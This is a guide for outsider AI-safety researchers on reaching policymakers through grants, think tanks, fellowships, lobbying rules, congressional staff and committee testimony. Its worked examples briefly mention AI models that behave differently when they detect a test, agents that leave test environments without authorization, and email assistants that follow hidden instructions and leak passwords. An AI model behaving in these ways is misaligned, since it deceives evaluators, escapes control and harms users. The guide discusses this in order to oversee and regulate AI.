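The Pentagon has a separate office for putting AI to use in the armed forces, and it has become harder to approach. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), published in the trade publication DefenseScoop, reports that the Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that existing solicitations would continue "uninterrupted". But the office's website now names only two of its leaders and no longer explains how the office is organised, and Pentagon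 spokespeople declined to provide the missing details. An outsider with a finding about military AI could struggle to work out whom to email, whereas DARPA's calls name a contact.

### Sending an unsolicited proposal

A researcher whose idea fits no open call can still send a US agency an unsolicited proposal. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, covers how agencies should handle these proposals. The government has been shortening the regulation since 2025, and agencies have been adopting the new text part by part. The conditions below long predate the rewrite, so applicants should check them against the version their agency uses.

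- The proposal has to be innovative and unique.
- The author has to have developed it independently, without government staff supervising or directing the work.
- It needs enough detail for the agency to see how the work could help its mission.
- It can't respond to a need that the agency has already published, or anticipate one that the agency could meet through open competition.

The second condition limits how much an agency's staff can help. An author can and should ask them beforehand what the agency needs and how to apply, but the proposal may no longer qualify if they help design the project. UK AISI's sponsors, by contrast, help applicants improve their proposals.

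A designated contact at the agency first checks that the proposal is valid, relates to the agency's mission, includes technical and cost information, and is signed by someone who can commit the applicant to the work. If the proposal fails this check, the agency should explain why in writing. If it passes, specialists evaluate its merit, its likely contribution, the applicant's abilities and the cost. A favourable evaluation doesn't guarantee a contract, because a technical office still has to find the money and the contracting officer usually has to justify buying from one source without competition.

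Agencies commonly return proposals because they can get the same thing elsewhere, because they are about to open similar work to competition, or because the work is unrelated to their mission. Suppose Owen offers to check a benefits agency's chatbots for signs that they behave differently under test. If the agency is already preparing to hire a company for AI testing, it will probably return his proposal and tell him to compete. It is less likely to do so if he shows that his method detects something ordinary testing misses.

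DARPA's office-wide calls for proposals cover so much that sending it an unsolicited one rarely makes sense. Unsolicited proposals are more useful at a civilian agency that faces a problem with AI but has no research programme on it.

An unsolicited proposal offers to do work in return for a contract, so Ruth can't use one just to recommend a law. If she wants an agency to adopt her 72-hour rule, she should send a letter or a comment. She could, however, propose to study how quickly companies report failures in an industry the agency regulates.

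Researchers often worry that an agency will give their idea to a contractor. They can mark the title page and the relevant pages of a proposal to say that the government may use the information only for evaluation. These markings don't protect anything the agency already knows or can learn from another source, so they offer little protection for an idea the researcher has already posted online.

### Is the money worth the conditions?

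A grant can pay for work that an independent researcher couldn't do alone. Owen needs to run his method on many models, which is expensive, and the Alignment Project offered computing credits and expert advice as well as cash. Research bodies may have data that outsiders can't get, such as records of failures in military systems. Somebody in government also has to read the results, at least to decide whether to make the next payment.

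UK AISI, ARIA and DARPA are open to unexpected ideas, but only within subjects they have already decided to support. A researcher who thinks a government has overlooked a danger altogether may find no call for proposals that fits, and rewriting the idea to fit one can remove what was new about it.

The Alignment Project raises a related worry because its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave $7.5 million and said that its contribution wouldn't influence which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But UK AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle mark down research that might embarrass it. This isn't evidence that any company has interfered, but an applicant who plans to criticise one of them may want to ask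 who will see the proposal.

Secrecy can hurt researchers without an institution more than others, because published work may be their only credential. After two years on a classified project, they could have nothing to show the next funder. DARPA usually lets people publish fundamental research, roughly the kind that scientists normally share, without asking permission. For more sensitive projects, researchers have to submit papers for review before publication, and the agency can object. Some work also requires a security clearance or US citizenship.

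Civilian grants have conditions too. UK AISI decides case by case whether to restrict publication, depending on the funder and the topic. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on. For-profit applicants may receive an investment in exchange for a share of the company, and investors can have their own reasons for keeping results private. UK AISI publishes its standard funding agreement in advance and rarely negotiates it, so Owen should read it before he spends weeks on a proposal. He should also ask in writing about any limit on publishing results that show his method failing.

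## Can a think tank carry an idea without employing its author?

Yes, a think tank can edit an idea from someone it doesn't employ, publish it under that person's name and take it to officials it already knows. At least two in Washington have invited anyone to pitch an idea in a few hundred words. But think tanks vary a lot in how closely they check ideas, and a polished memo can rest on research that nobody has tested.

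### From a pitch to a briefing

A think tank first decides whether an idea fits its subject and whether an official could act on it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit, asks people pitching ideas why to act now and who the "customer" is, meaning the official or body that would carry out the plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which works on science and technology policy, says it only considers projects that would otherwise happen too slowly or not at all. Ruth's 72-hour reporting rule should pass that test, because companies gain little from reporting their own failures.

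Officials who aren't interested in AI safety may still want an idea for other reasons. Whittlestone points out that a government that can monitor AI closely will be better at spotting useful technology. Ruth could make the same case for incident reports.

The next step is review. According to On Think Tanks, review in a formal system is mandatory and written, and the think tank decides in advance which publications need it, who picks the reviewers and what they should look for. Short documents may get less review, even though they are the ones an official is most likely to read. RTI Press' *Information and Instructions for Reviewers*, from the publishing arm of a large American research institute, requires at least two expert reviews for most publications but only one for a policy brief.

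RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government, publishes unusually detailed research standards. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) groups them under six headings. RAND applies the standards when a project starts, while it is under way and when reviewers assess the finished product. If Ruth joined a RAND project on her rule, the team would have to meet all of them.

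- **Engagement:** talk to people the rule would affect, such as company incident teams and the officials who would receive the reports.
- **Inclusion:** describe opposing views fairly, including the companies' reasons for disliking the rule, and weigh them by the evidence.
- **Relevance:** show that the work is timely and feasible, and change the plan if circumstances change.
- **Rigor:** use suitable methods and make only recommendations that follow from the findings.
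- **Transparency:** report the data, methods, assumptions, limitations and sources of support.
- **Legitimacy:** avoid conflicts of interest and stay independent.

A reviewer could use this list to catch a common weakness in outsiders' papers, which is recommending more than the evidence supports. Ruth's study of 40 incidents might show that companies disclose slowly, but it wouldn't show that 72 hours is the right limit. RAND doesn't specify in the standards how many reviewers a report needs or how many must come from outside, so an author should ask.

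The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a much smaller think tank, relies heavily on supervision in its fellowship for newcomers. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows on the research track settle their question with a supervisor in the first weeks. They then have weekly meetings and can present unfinished work to the institute's researchers. A supervisor can catch a mistake before it wastes a month of work, whereas a reviewer sees it only in the draft. But a supervisor who helped choose the question is less likely to notice that it was the wrong one. IAPS may also send reports to outside reviewers, but it doesn't promise to in its description of the fellowship.

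The editors then turn the research into a memo. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants two or three pages, under 1,000 words, on the problem, the opportunity and what the federal government should do, although some of its published memos run much longer. One of them appears with FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It deals with an executive order under which the National Security Agency helps set a secret test for powerful models and decides which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing and the agency keep the final decision. It names the regulation that would let the Defense Department assign the work, sets out five steps and estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million. It suggests a one-year pilot if the full sum isn't available.

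An official could start work from that memo without writing to its author. To reach the same standard, Ruth would have to name a regulator with the power to demand reports, say how many staff it needs and suggest a cheaper version. She would also have to cut her account of the 40 incidents to a sentence and a link.

The think tank may then brief officials or introduce the author to them. It often knows which official handles the subject and when a decision is due, which an outsider could spend weeks finding out. Ruth should ask to attend any briefing, because staff who didn't do the research may claim more than it supports.

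### Which open calls still run?

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began as a collection of essays by invited authors. IFP opened submissions to everyone on 23 January 2026 and still described the call as open in early September. The subjects include evaluating AI models, keeping them under human control and adapting institutions to AI.

1. The author sends a pitch of 200 to 400 words.
2. If IFP likes the pitch, it asks for a more detailed outline.
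3. If the outline is promising, IFP's staff and outside experts help the author write a plan of up to 2,000 words.
4. IFP publishes the plan and introduces the author to funders, possible partners and policymakers.

IFP expects the work to take 8 to 14 weeks from accepted pitch to publication, and pays the author $10,000. Someone who has an idea but no time to write it up can still send a pitch. If another author turns it into a plan that IFP publishes, IFP credits the person who pitched it and pays them $1,000. Owen could pitch a project to build and maintain a public test for models that detect evaluations. He would need to explain why AI companies won't build one themselves.

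IFP doesn't give an acceptance rate. In early September it listed 17 proposals, only one of them published since the call opened, so outsiders may not get a quick result.

It is less certain whether the FAS call is still open. In June 2025, FAS was accepting ideas year-round, in 350 words or fewer, and reviewing them monthly. It expected successful authors to spend about 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months answering its editors, and mentioned no fee. In June 2026, FAS was still publishing memos from shorter, single-topic calls, including ten on trust and fairness in AI. A researcher should email FAS to check before writing for the general call.

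### Fellowships and other arrangements short of a job

A fellowship gives an outsider a temporary affiliation and help with one idea. The *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) takes five hours a week, so fellows can keep a job. They get training and a mentor, publish a memo, and meet policymakers in Washington at the end. FAS aims the fellowship at people early or midway in their careers who have little policy experience, but they must already have a concrete proposal and a credible way to get it adopted. Ruth fits that description well. FAS says more than 3,700 people applied for the current round, so even if it took 37 fellows, it would reject 99% of applicants.

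IAPS offers more time and money but less freedom. It usually assigns fellows to a supervisor's existing project and accepts only a few independent proposals in each round. Mentors also make the final decision on whom they take. Selection runs from early autumn to December and includes a written task, a short recorded interview and a live interview. More than half of previous fellows extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks.

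Two other programmes have narrower entry rules. GovAI, which researches AI governance, requires fellows to work in Washington and doesn't sponsor visas, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is for conservative policy professionals already in Washington, who meet weekly to discuss AI. This fellowship teaches people about policy and isn't mainly a way to publish a proposal.

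| Arrangement | Who it suits | Pay | Time | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP open call | Anyone with a concrete project | $10,000 on publication | 8–14 weeks after IFP accepts the pitch | No rate given |
| FAS open call | Anyone with an idea for the federal government | None mentioned | 10–15 hours over a couple of months | No rate given |
| FAS fellowship, 2026–27 | People new to policy who have a proposal | $5,000, plus help with travel | Five hours a week for five months | More than 3,700 applicants |
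| IAPS fellowship, spring 2027 | People who want a career in AI policy | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Three months, usually full-time | Up to 45 places |
| GovAI fellowship, summer 2026 | People with the right to work in the US | $21,000 | Three months, usually full-time | No rate given |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Conservative policy professionals in Washington | Not stated | Eight weeks, part-time | No rate given |

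Applications have closed for the FAS, IAPS and Foundation for American Innovation fellowship rounds in the table. The table shows the latest terms, which may change for the next round.

Co-authorship has no formal application process, so Owen could write to an analyst whose report discusses model testing and offer to contribute a technical section. The analyst's employer would review and promote the result, and Owen would get a publication that officials recognise. He would usually work unpaid and share the credit. Before he hands over unpublished data, he should agree in writing which findings the paper will include.

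A think tank can also pay an outside researcher to write a paper, usually on a topic it has already chosen. Its staff must have heard of the researcher, so someone without a reputation is more likely to get a commission after publishing a preprint or a good memo.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs fellowships that place scientists and engineers in federal agencies and Congress, usually for a year. Applicants need US citizenship and either a doctorate or a master's degree in engineering with at least three years' experience. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in government and think tanks. All three programmes pay their fellows. Terms and host offices change from year to year.

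The host office decides what the fellow works on. If Owen joined an agency, he might spend the year on procurement and never mention his detection method. Ethics rules could also limit how much he promoted it. But he would learn how the agency makes decisions, which could help him more later.

### What happened to one proposal

*The Replication Engine* is one of the few AI proposals by outside authors for which a think tank reports a result in Congress. It proposes using AI to check, on a large scale, whether published scientific findings hold up. Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli, who wrote it, were outsiders to IFP but not unknown. Both work on using AI this way at the Institute for Replication, which organises such checks, and Brodeur is also a university economist.

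The proposal responded to an invitation from IFP, which had asked a broad question about what America needs to build before advanced AI arrives. IFP published the plan on 11 August 2025 with others on science and security. It already had part of its audience in Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico who had a project to speed up American science. IFP quotes him thanking it for coordinating proposals to guide that project.

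By late January 2026, IFP had reported that a bill based on *The Replication Engine* was "being drafted to be introduced in Congress". In its announcement, IFP didn't name the sponsor or say whether Heinrich's office was involved. Reaching the drafting stage within six months is a good result for a proposal, but most bills never become law.

IFP reports a bigger success for another proposal in the same collection, a plan for new kinds of research laboratory. It says the plan inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill. But Caleb Watney, one of IFP's founders, wrote the plan, so its success doesn't show how an outsider's proposal would do.

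Claims that a memo influenced policy call for caution, even when officials did act. The Federation of American Scientists says that Lauren Shum's memo on leaded aviation fuel helped prompt the Environmental Protection Agency's October 2023 finding that the fuel's emissions endanger public health. But environmental groups had been petitioning the agency about the fuel since 2006, so the memo may have helped at the right moment without being the reason for the finding. Think tanks also have an incentive to publicize the memos that worked.

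### What a tax-exempt think tank may say about a law

Most US think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits their lobbying and bars them from supporting or opposing candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal* (2024) warns that an organisation can lose its tax-exempt status for prohibited political activity.

Lobbying has a narrower meaning in this law than in ordinary speech. A think tank lobbies directly when it gives a legislator, or an official helping to write a law, its view on specific legislation, including a proposed law that nobody has introduced yet. It does grassroots lobbying when it gives the public its view on such legislation and encourages people to act on it. Asking an agency to change its own rules generally doesn't count as lobbying, so a think tank could press a regulator to adopt Ruth's 72-hour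 deadline without using any of its lobbying allowance.

A charity can do some lobbying on legislation. Many choose to follow a spending formula that lets a charity with $500,000 a year in spending on its charitable work use up to $100,000 for lobbying. No more than a quarter of that can go to grass-roots lobbying. Private foundations, which fund much of the research on AI risk, are taxed on their lobbying, so they mostly avoid it.

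The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists four kinds of communication that don't count as lobbying: nonpartisan analysis, discussion of broad social and economic problems, replies to requests for technical advice, and an organisation's defence of its own existence or powers. Requests for technical advice must come in writing from a legislative body or committee, so an informal question from one senator's aide isn't enough.

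The exception for nonpartisan analysis matters most to researchers. A report can qualify even if it takes a side on legislation, but it must treat the facts fairly. Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) explains that the report must discuss the facts fully enough for the public to reach its own conclusion. It also can't go only to people who already favour one side, and it can't directly tell readers to contact their legislators. Private foundations can use the exception too.

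Ruth's report could therefore conclude that Congress should require companies to report escaped agents within 72 hours, provided it also covers the cost to companies and the risk of hurried, inaccurate reports. It could even name the senators who oppose the measure. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, naming them encourages action only indirectly, so the exception may still apply. The report would lose the exception if it added "call your senator today," and might lose it if it were later attached to a campaign that tells people to call.

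Some lawyers are more cautious. The law firm Morgan Lewis says an analysis can conclude that legislation is appropriate, but distributing it shouldn't involve advocating a law to carry out the findings. A think tank that follows this advice may delete a sentence that another would publish. Ruth should ask a think tank about its policy before the last round of editing.

The fairness requirement also affects tone. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* describes a similar test for advocacy that claims to be educational, another activity the tax code allows charities. The tax authorities look at how an organisation makes its case, and they count unsupported claims, distorted facts and inflammatory language against it. A measured, sourced report on AI risk is safer than one that mainly tries to frighten people.

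These limits apply to organisations and their money, so Ruth can still tell her senator how to vote when she writes as a private citizen. If she writes as a fellow, on work time, the think tank may have to count her letter as its own lobbying.

### Do funders decide what think tanks study?

Critics say donors influence think tanks mainly by choosing which questions to fund. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) described worries about RAND's links to technology billionaires. RAND had advised on President Biden's executive order on AI, and the House science committee was concerned about how outside research might influence NIST's work under the order.

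According to RAND's *Research Integrity*, RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them, names the funders of published research and has policies to protect researchers' independence. These safeguards make it harder for a funder to change a study's findings. They do much less to ensure that studies no funder wants get done, and a disclosure page doesn't list those studies.

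Other think tanks may reveal less, because US law generally lets them keep donors' names from the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. An author can still ask who pays for the programme and whether funders see drafts. These questions matter most when a proposal would cost a funder or adviser money. For instance, the advisers to IFP's open call include a co-founder of OpenAI. Ruth should therefore ask who will judge her proposal, as she would with UK AISI's industry-backed grants.

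### Does a small network vouch for its own members?

In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the improvements that come from expert criticism. Rep. Foushee's office (2023) published extracts from the letter.

Careers in AI policy give the criticism some support. Former IAPS fellows have taken jobs at RAND and IFP, and a RAND researcher has mentored IAPS fellows. Two of the five advisers IFP names for its open call are the chair and chief executive of ARIA, the British research funder. An official who hears three organisations praise the same idea may not realise that the people praising it know one another well.

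Think tanks can reply that any new specialism starts with few experts and grows through fellowships for newcomers. FAS doesn't require policy experience, and RAND's standards call for a wide range of views. The reply has some merit, but newcomers who learn from the existing experts may also pick up their blind spots. Ruth can help guard against this by asking the think tank to send her draft to a sceptic, such as a lawyer who has defended companies against reporting duties. Support from two think tanks with different politics would also be more persuasive, since Republican and Democratic offices tend to rely on different ones.

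### Who controls the text?

An author who accepts a think tank's help gives up some control over the text. Editors may cut statements of uncertainty to fit a finding into two pages, or drop a recommendation they think no official will accept. Publication can also limit how the text is reused. RAND, for example, requires permission to reproduce its publications or reuse them in another form.

Think tanks argue that a memo has to meet an official's needs, and that an author who insists on including every caveat may get none of them read. They don't always claim ownership of the idea. IFP, for example, promises to claim no intellectual property related to an author's idea and to take no stake in any company that comes out of it. But the promise doesn't cover who decides the wording of a disputed sentence.

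Marta should post her full experiment as a preprint before she works on a memo about it, after removing any emails that still work as attacks. The preprint keeps the method and the uncertainty on record, even if the think tank's editors cut them from the memo. She should also get the think tank to agree that she can approve the final text or withdraw her name from it. If the editors change "31 of 500 emails exposed a password" to "AI assistants routinely leak passwords", an official who checks the claim will blame her.

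## How can a researcher reach legislators and their staff directly?

A researcher can email a legislator's office, answer a committee's call for evidence or ask to testify, and none of these requires an employer. The first reader is usually an aide.

### Who reads technical material in a legislature?

Each member of the US Congress has personal staff who cover every subject the member might vote on. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash ranks them from most to least influential: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and interns and fellows. The order varies by office, and some members rely on an intern who knows a subject well.

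Research usually goes to people in the middle of that list. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, surveyed the staff handling child and family policy in congressional offices. The respondents included 36 legislative assistants but only two chiefs of staff. About one in six offices had anyone with a doctorate, so Owen should write his explanation of how to spot test-aware models for an intelligent reader who has never trained a model.

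Committee staff specialise more than the staff in a legislator's own office. They plan hearings, suggest witnesses and rewrite bills, so they can do more with a detailed proposal. Legislatures also run research services, which vary in how open they are to outsiders.

| Reader | What they do | How an outsider can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Personal staff in Congress | Advise one member, draft bills, prepare questions | By email or in a meeting |
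| Committee staff in Congress | Plan hearings and revise bills | By email, or with a statement for the hearing record |
| Congressional Research Service | Answers members' questions and writes reports | It takes no public submissions, but an analyst may read a paper someone sends |
| Government Accountability Office | Audits programmes and assesses new technology for Congress | Its teams interview outside experts |
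| UK select committees | Investigate a subject and question ministers | Written evidence from anyone |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | Writes briefings on research for both Houses | It invites contributions to briefings in progress |

POST would suit Owen. Its advisers interview specialists, write a short briefing and send the draft to outside reviewers. If POST announced a briefing on how to test AI models, he could send his paper and offer to talk. POST doesn't recommend policies, so Ruth's 72-hour reporting rule could appear only as one option among several.

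In the European Parliament, a member called the rapporteur leads the work on each proposed law, and other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow it. A researcher with a comment on a proposed law should write to those members' offices first.

### Asking for a meeting

A meeting with congressional staff takes little preparation beyond the research itself.

1. The researcher finds the aide who handles technology, starting with their own representative and senators. The office will usually give the name by phone.
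2. They send a short email that says who they are, what they found and what they want to discuss. Constituents should mention it in the subject line. If nobody answers, they write once more after a few working days.
3. They prepare one printed page with the result, the request and a link to the full paper.
4. At the meeting, in person or by video, they explain the result in a couple of minutes and then let the aide ask questions.
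5. They send the page and anything they promised the same day, and write again when they have something new.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment from the summer of 2013 that gives some idea of how often such emails work. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who hadn't cosponsored the bill. It asked each office for a half-hour meeting between the member and about a dozen local CREDO supporters, and sent a second email if the office didn't reply.

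All the supporters had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as donors, and the emails to the other 127 described them as constituents.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Anyone at the level of legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
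| Anyone in the office | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The percentages in the top row represent only three and eight offices, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. However, Kalla and Broockman calculate that chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The experiment's results are fairly encouraging for a researcher who has never made a donation. More than half of the offices agreed to see ordinary constituents, and a legislative assistant is usually the right person to explain an experiment to anyway. But a single researcher from another state may do worse than a dozen local voters. Marta could improve her chances by bringing two local business owners who use AI office assistants like the one that leaked passwords in her experiment.

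### Briefing Congress in 2023

Akash held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, when few people in Washington had settled views on AI. He had done little policy work before, but he worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and named it in the short email he sent to technology staff. He was also helping the center respond to a federal request for comments on AI accountability, which gave him a reason to contact them.

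Most of the people he spoke to were curious and glad that someone would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. He had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They also asked about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without losing to China. Many agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous but had no plans to work on the issue. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's.

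Akash thinks most of the trip's value came from finding a few allies. He counted roughly four staff members, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. He also met two members of Congress through their staff. He admits the meetings are hard to judge, because staff are polite to visitors and wouldn't have told him if he had wasted their time.

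Many staff asked whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. He says he would bring some next time, along with business cards and a one-page summary, which he only started carrying halfway through. His group's response to the federal request ran to more than 20 pages, and he wishes he had made it much shorter. He also wishes he had written down his reasons for going and shared them with others in the field. He had consulted 10 to 20 of them, but rumours still spread that he had acted without asking anyone.

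### What had changed by 2026

By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI, by advocates' count. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. A researcher can look up what a member has already said and start the conversation there.

An advocate who had spent two years meeting European and international officials was much less optimistic than Akash. He wrote in 2026 that many of the senior people he met had never discussed catastrophic risk, and that he expected almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting. He cited research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion tested, changed voters' attitudes only slightly. Meeting officials is only loosely comparable to canvassing voters, but he is probably right that several people need to raise an idea independently,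 and more than once.

Both men came to regret playing down the risks that worried them most. Akash usually put loss of control in a longer list of dangers and says he would now emphasise it more. The European advocate's organisation had removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. Caution can make sense, because an official who thinks a visitor is alarmist may ignore the rest of what they say. Marta can leave extinction out, since her leaked passwords matter whatever anyone thinks about it. But Ruth needs to explain that her rule exists to catch early signs that people are losing control of AI agents, because an aide who doesn't know that will struggle to defend the rule when a company complains about the paperwork.

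### Draft text that says who must do what

Draft legislation can be very short. Advocates who have written AI bills say that three pages can be enough, and that small errors of form don't matter because Congress has its own lawyers, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, to fix them. The value of drafting is that it forces the author to make choices. Ruth might begin with a sentence like this:

*A developer that learns that one of its AI agents has left a test environment without authorization shall report the event to the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours.*

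She then has to define "developer" and "left a test environment", say what the report must contain, and decide who may see it and what happens to a company that doesn't report. She can build on a 2022 law that requires the same agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. If the agency has no power to demand reports about AI agents, her proposal would fail there, but Congress can grant that power in a bill.

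Akash later helped draft legislation for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. People who saw the group's model bill often asked which department should run the new office it proposed. The group found that NIST didn't want to host enforcement, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. It probably wouldn't have learned this from academic papers, which seldom discuss what an agency is willing to do.

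A researcher with a technical result can suggest an addition to an existing bill instead of writing a new one. Marta could offer one sentence for a bill on government purchasing, requiring suppliers to test AI assistants against hidden instructions and report the failure rate. She should first check whether her grant allows lobbying.

### What happens when someone makes the introduction

Crowley and colleagues tested whether congressional offices use more research when an intermediary finds them suitable researchers. They randomly assigned 96 offices and, separately, 226 researchers to a matching programme or a control group. In the programme, trained staff asked each office which child and family policy issues it was working on. They taught the researchers how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, then arranged meetings between small teams of researchers and the offices that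 needed their expertise. Control offices received research material that was already public, and control researchers received ordinary training materials.

Over the next six months, 23.3% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced child and family bills that mentioned research, though the matched offices were no more likely to introduce child and family bills overall. Their staff also valued research 7% more as a way to understand problems, but staff in both groups gave similar answers about using it to shape a particular policy or to argue for one they already supported. Researchers in the programme maintained roughly the same level of contact with policymakers during the trial, while those in the control group had less contact as it went on.

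The bills are better evidence than the survey, because the survey's 7% difference is only just statistically significant and wouldn't be after a standard correction for asking about three kinds of use. But a bill can mention research without following it, and Crowley and colleagues counted phrases such as calls for more studies as well as findings. They also designed the programme they were testing.

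Crowley and Scott's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that behavioural health bills were over three times more likely to become law if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. This doesn't show that adding a citation helps a bill pass, because experienced legislators with capable staff may be better both at citing evidence and at passing laws.

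An independent researcher can copy the programme's first step by asking an office what it is working on before offering anything. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests for things like briefs, speakers and policy analysis. State legislators may want help too. One participant in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, said it would be great "if academics contacted us more".

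A researcher can also ask what form the answer should take and when the office needs it. According to the review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, legislators and their staff prefer different formats, and they often have only weeks or months to act. A researcher with no teaching or committee duties may be able to answer faster than a professor.

### Written evidence to a UK select committee

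Select committees in the House of Commons and House of Lords investigate subjects and publish recommendations. Anyone can send them written evidence for free.

1. The committee announces an inquiry with a list of questions and a deadline, usually some weeks away.
2. The researcher writes a submission that answers some of those questions. It should normally be no longer than 3,000 words, with numbered paragraphs, a short summary and a sentence about who the author is.
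3. The researcher uploads it through the inquiry's web page. Committees want material written for them, so a published paper should go in as a link, with its main result explained in the text.
4. The committee decides whether to accept and publish the submission. Until it does, the author shouldn't publish the text elsewhere.
5. Committee staff use the written evidence to prepare questions and suggest witnesses. The committee invites some of these people to speak.
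6. The committee publishes its report, and the government normally replies within two months.

This route is unusually useful because, if the committee adopts Ruth's rule as a recommendation, ministers have to say publicly whether they accept it. They often refuse, but she would then have their reasons to work with.

Once a committee accepts evidence, parliamentary privilege protects the author from being sued over it. That could matter to a researcher who criticises a large company and has no employer's lawyers to help. Committees can also keep a submission confidential or leave out the author's name, but the author has to ask when sending it.

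A submission should contain at least one recommendation that the committee could copy into its report, such as "The government should require developers to report escaped AI agents within 72 hours." The committee can adopt or reject that more easily than a request for ministers to "take the risk seriously", which doesn't specify any action.

### Testifying in Congress, a state or a city

The majority party on a congressional committee picks most of the witnesses for a hearing and the minority usually gets at least one, so a researcher who wants to testify should write to both parties' committee staff. A witness sends written testimony beforehand, summarises it in about five minutes and answers questions. Witnesses in the House also disclose certain government and foreign funding.

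The witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI in September 2024 suggest that committees tend to look for inside knowledge of AI companies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists two witnesses with university affiliations and two, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders, only by their former jobs at Google and OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced all four as people who had seen from inside how large companies handle safety. A witness can therefore testify without a current institutional affiliation, but most independent researchers don't have this inside knowledge.

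A researcher who isn't testifying at a hearing can offer a statement for the record. Committees generally announce hearings at least a week ahead, so the researcher could send the staff one page beforehand with two questions that a senator might ask a company witness, such as how often its assistant obeys hidden instructions. The researcher could then ask the committee, or a friendly member, to add the full statement to the official record, which often stays open for a week or two after the hearing. The committee can say no, and nobody has to read the statement. But if a senator asks one of the questions, the company has to respond in public.

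States and cities are much more open to public testimony. Many state legislatures let anyone sign up to speak for a few minutes on a bill or send written testimony. The New York City Council does the same and normally accepts written testimony for three days after a hearing.

Researchers who testify at an open hearing may still get little press attention. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that the Council's AI hearing on 5 October 2026 had 14 panels and dozens of speakers scheduled. Press attention went mostly to former employees of AI companies and to the companies themselves. The best-known witness was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and told the Council that AI could cause human extinction. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes him as a little-known engineer until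 his posts about leaving caught worldwide attention. Two other former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, testified by video, so a witness doesn't need to pay for travel.

The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to put a number on the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1% or 20%, because neither was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". The headline summary of *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) was that the companies couldn't say how big the risk was. A researcher should expect the same question. Marta can't estimate the chance of catastrophe either, but she can say that one assistant leaked a password in 31 of 500 attempts and explain how she measured it.

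The Council also had specific bills to discuss. According to KSAT, they would require companies to reveal details of their AI tools, require an outside body to approve systems in the city, and let whistleblowers receive a share of the fines when a company broke the law. Dugan also mentions a proposal for a city-run "kill switch". Owen could explain to the Council that an outside tester may approve a model that behaves well only because it has detected the test, and suggest a sentence requiring testers to check for this. A city can't control what companies do elsewhere, but other legislatures could copy a bill that works in New York.

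### Evidence for two parties

Republicans and Democrats in Congress mostly cite different research. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (April 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang analysed 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. Only 5% to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides, compared with the 12% to 13% expected if party made no difference.

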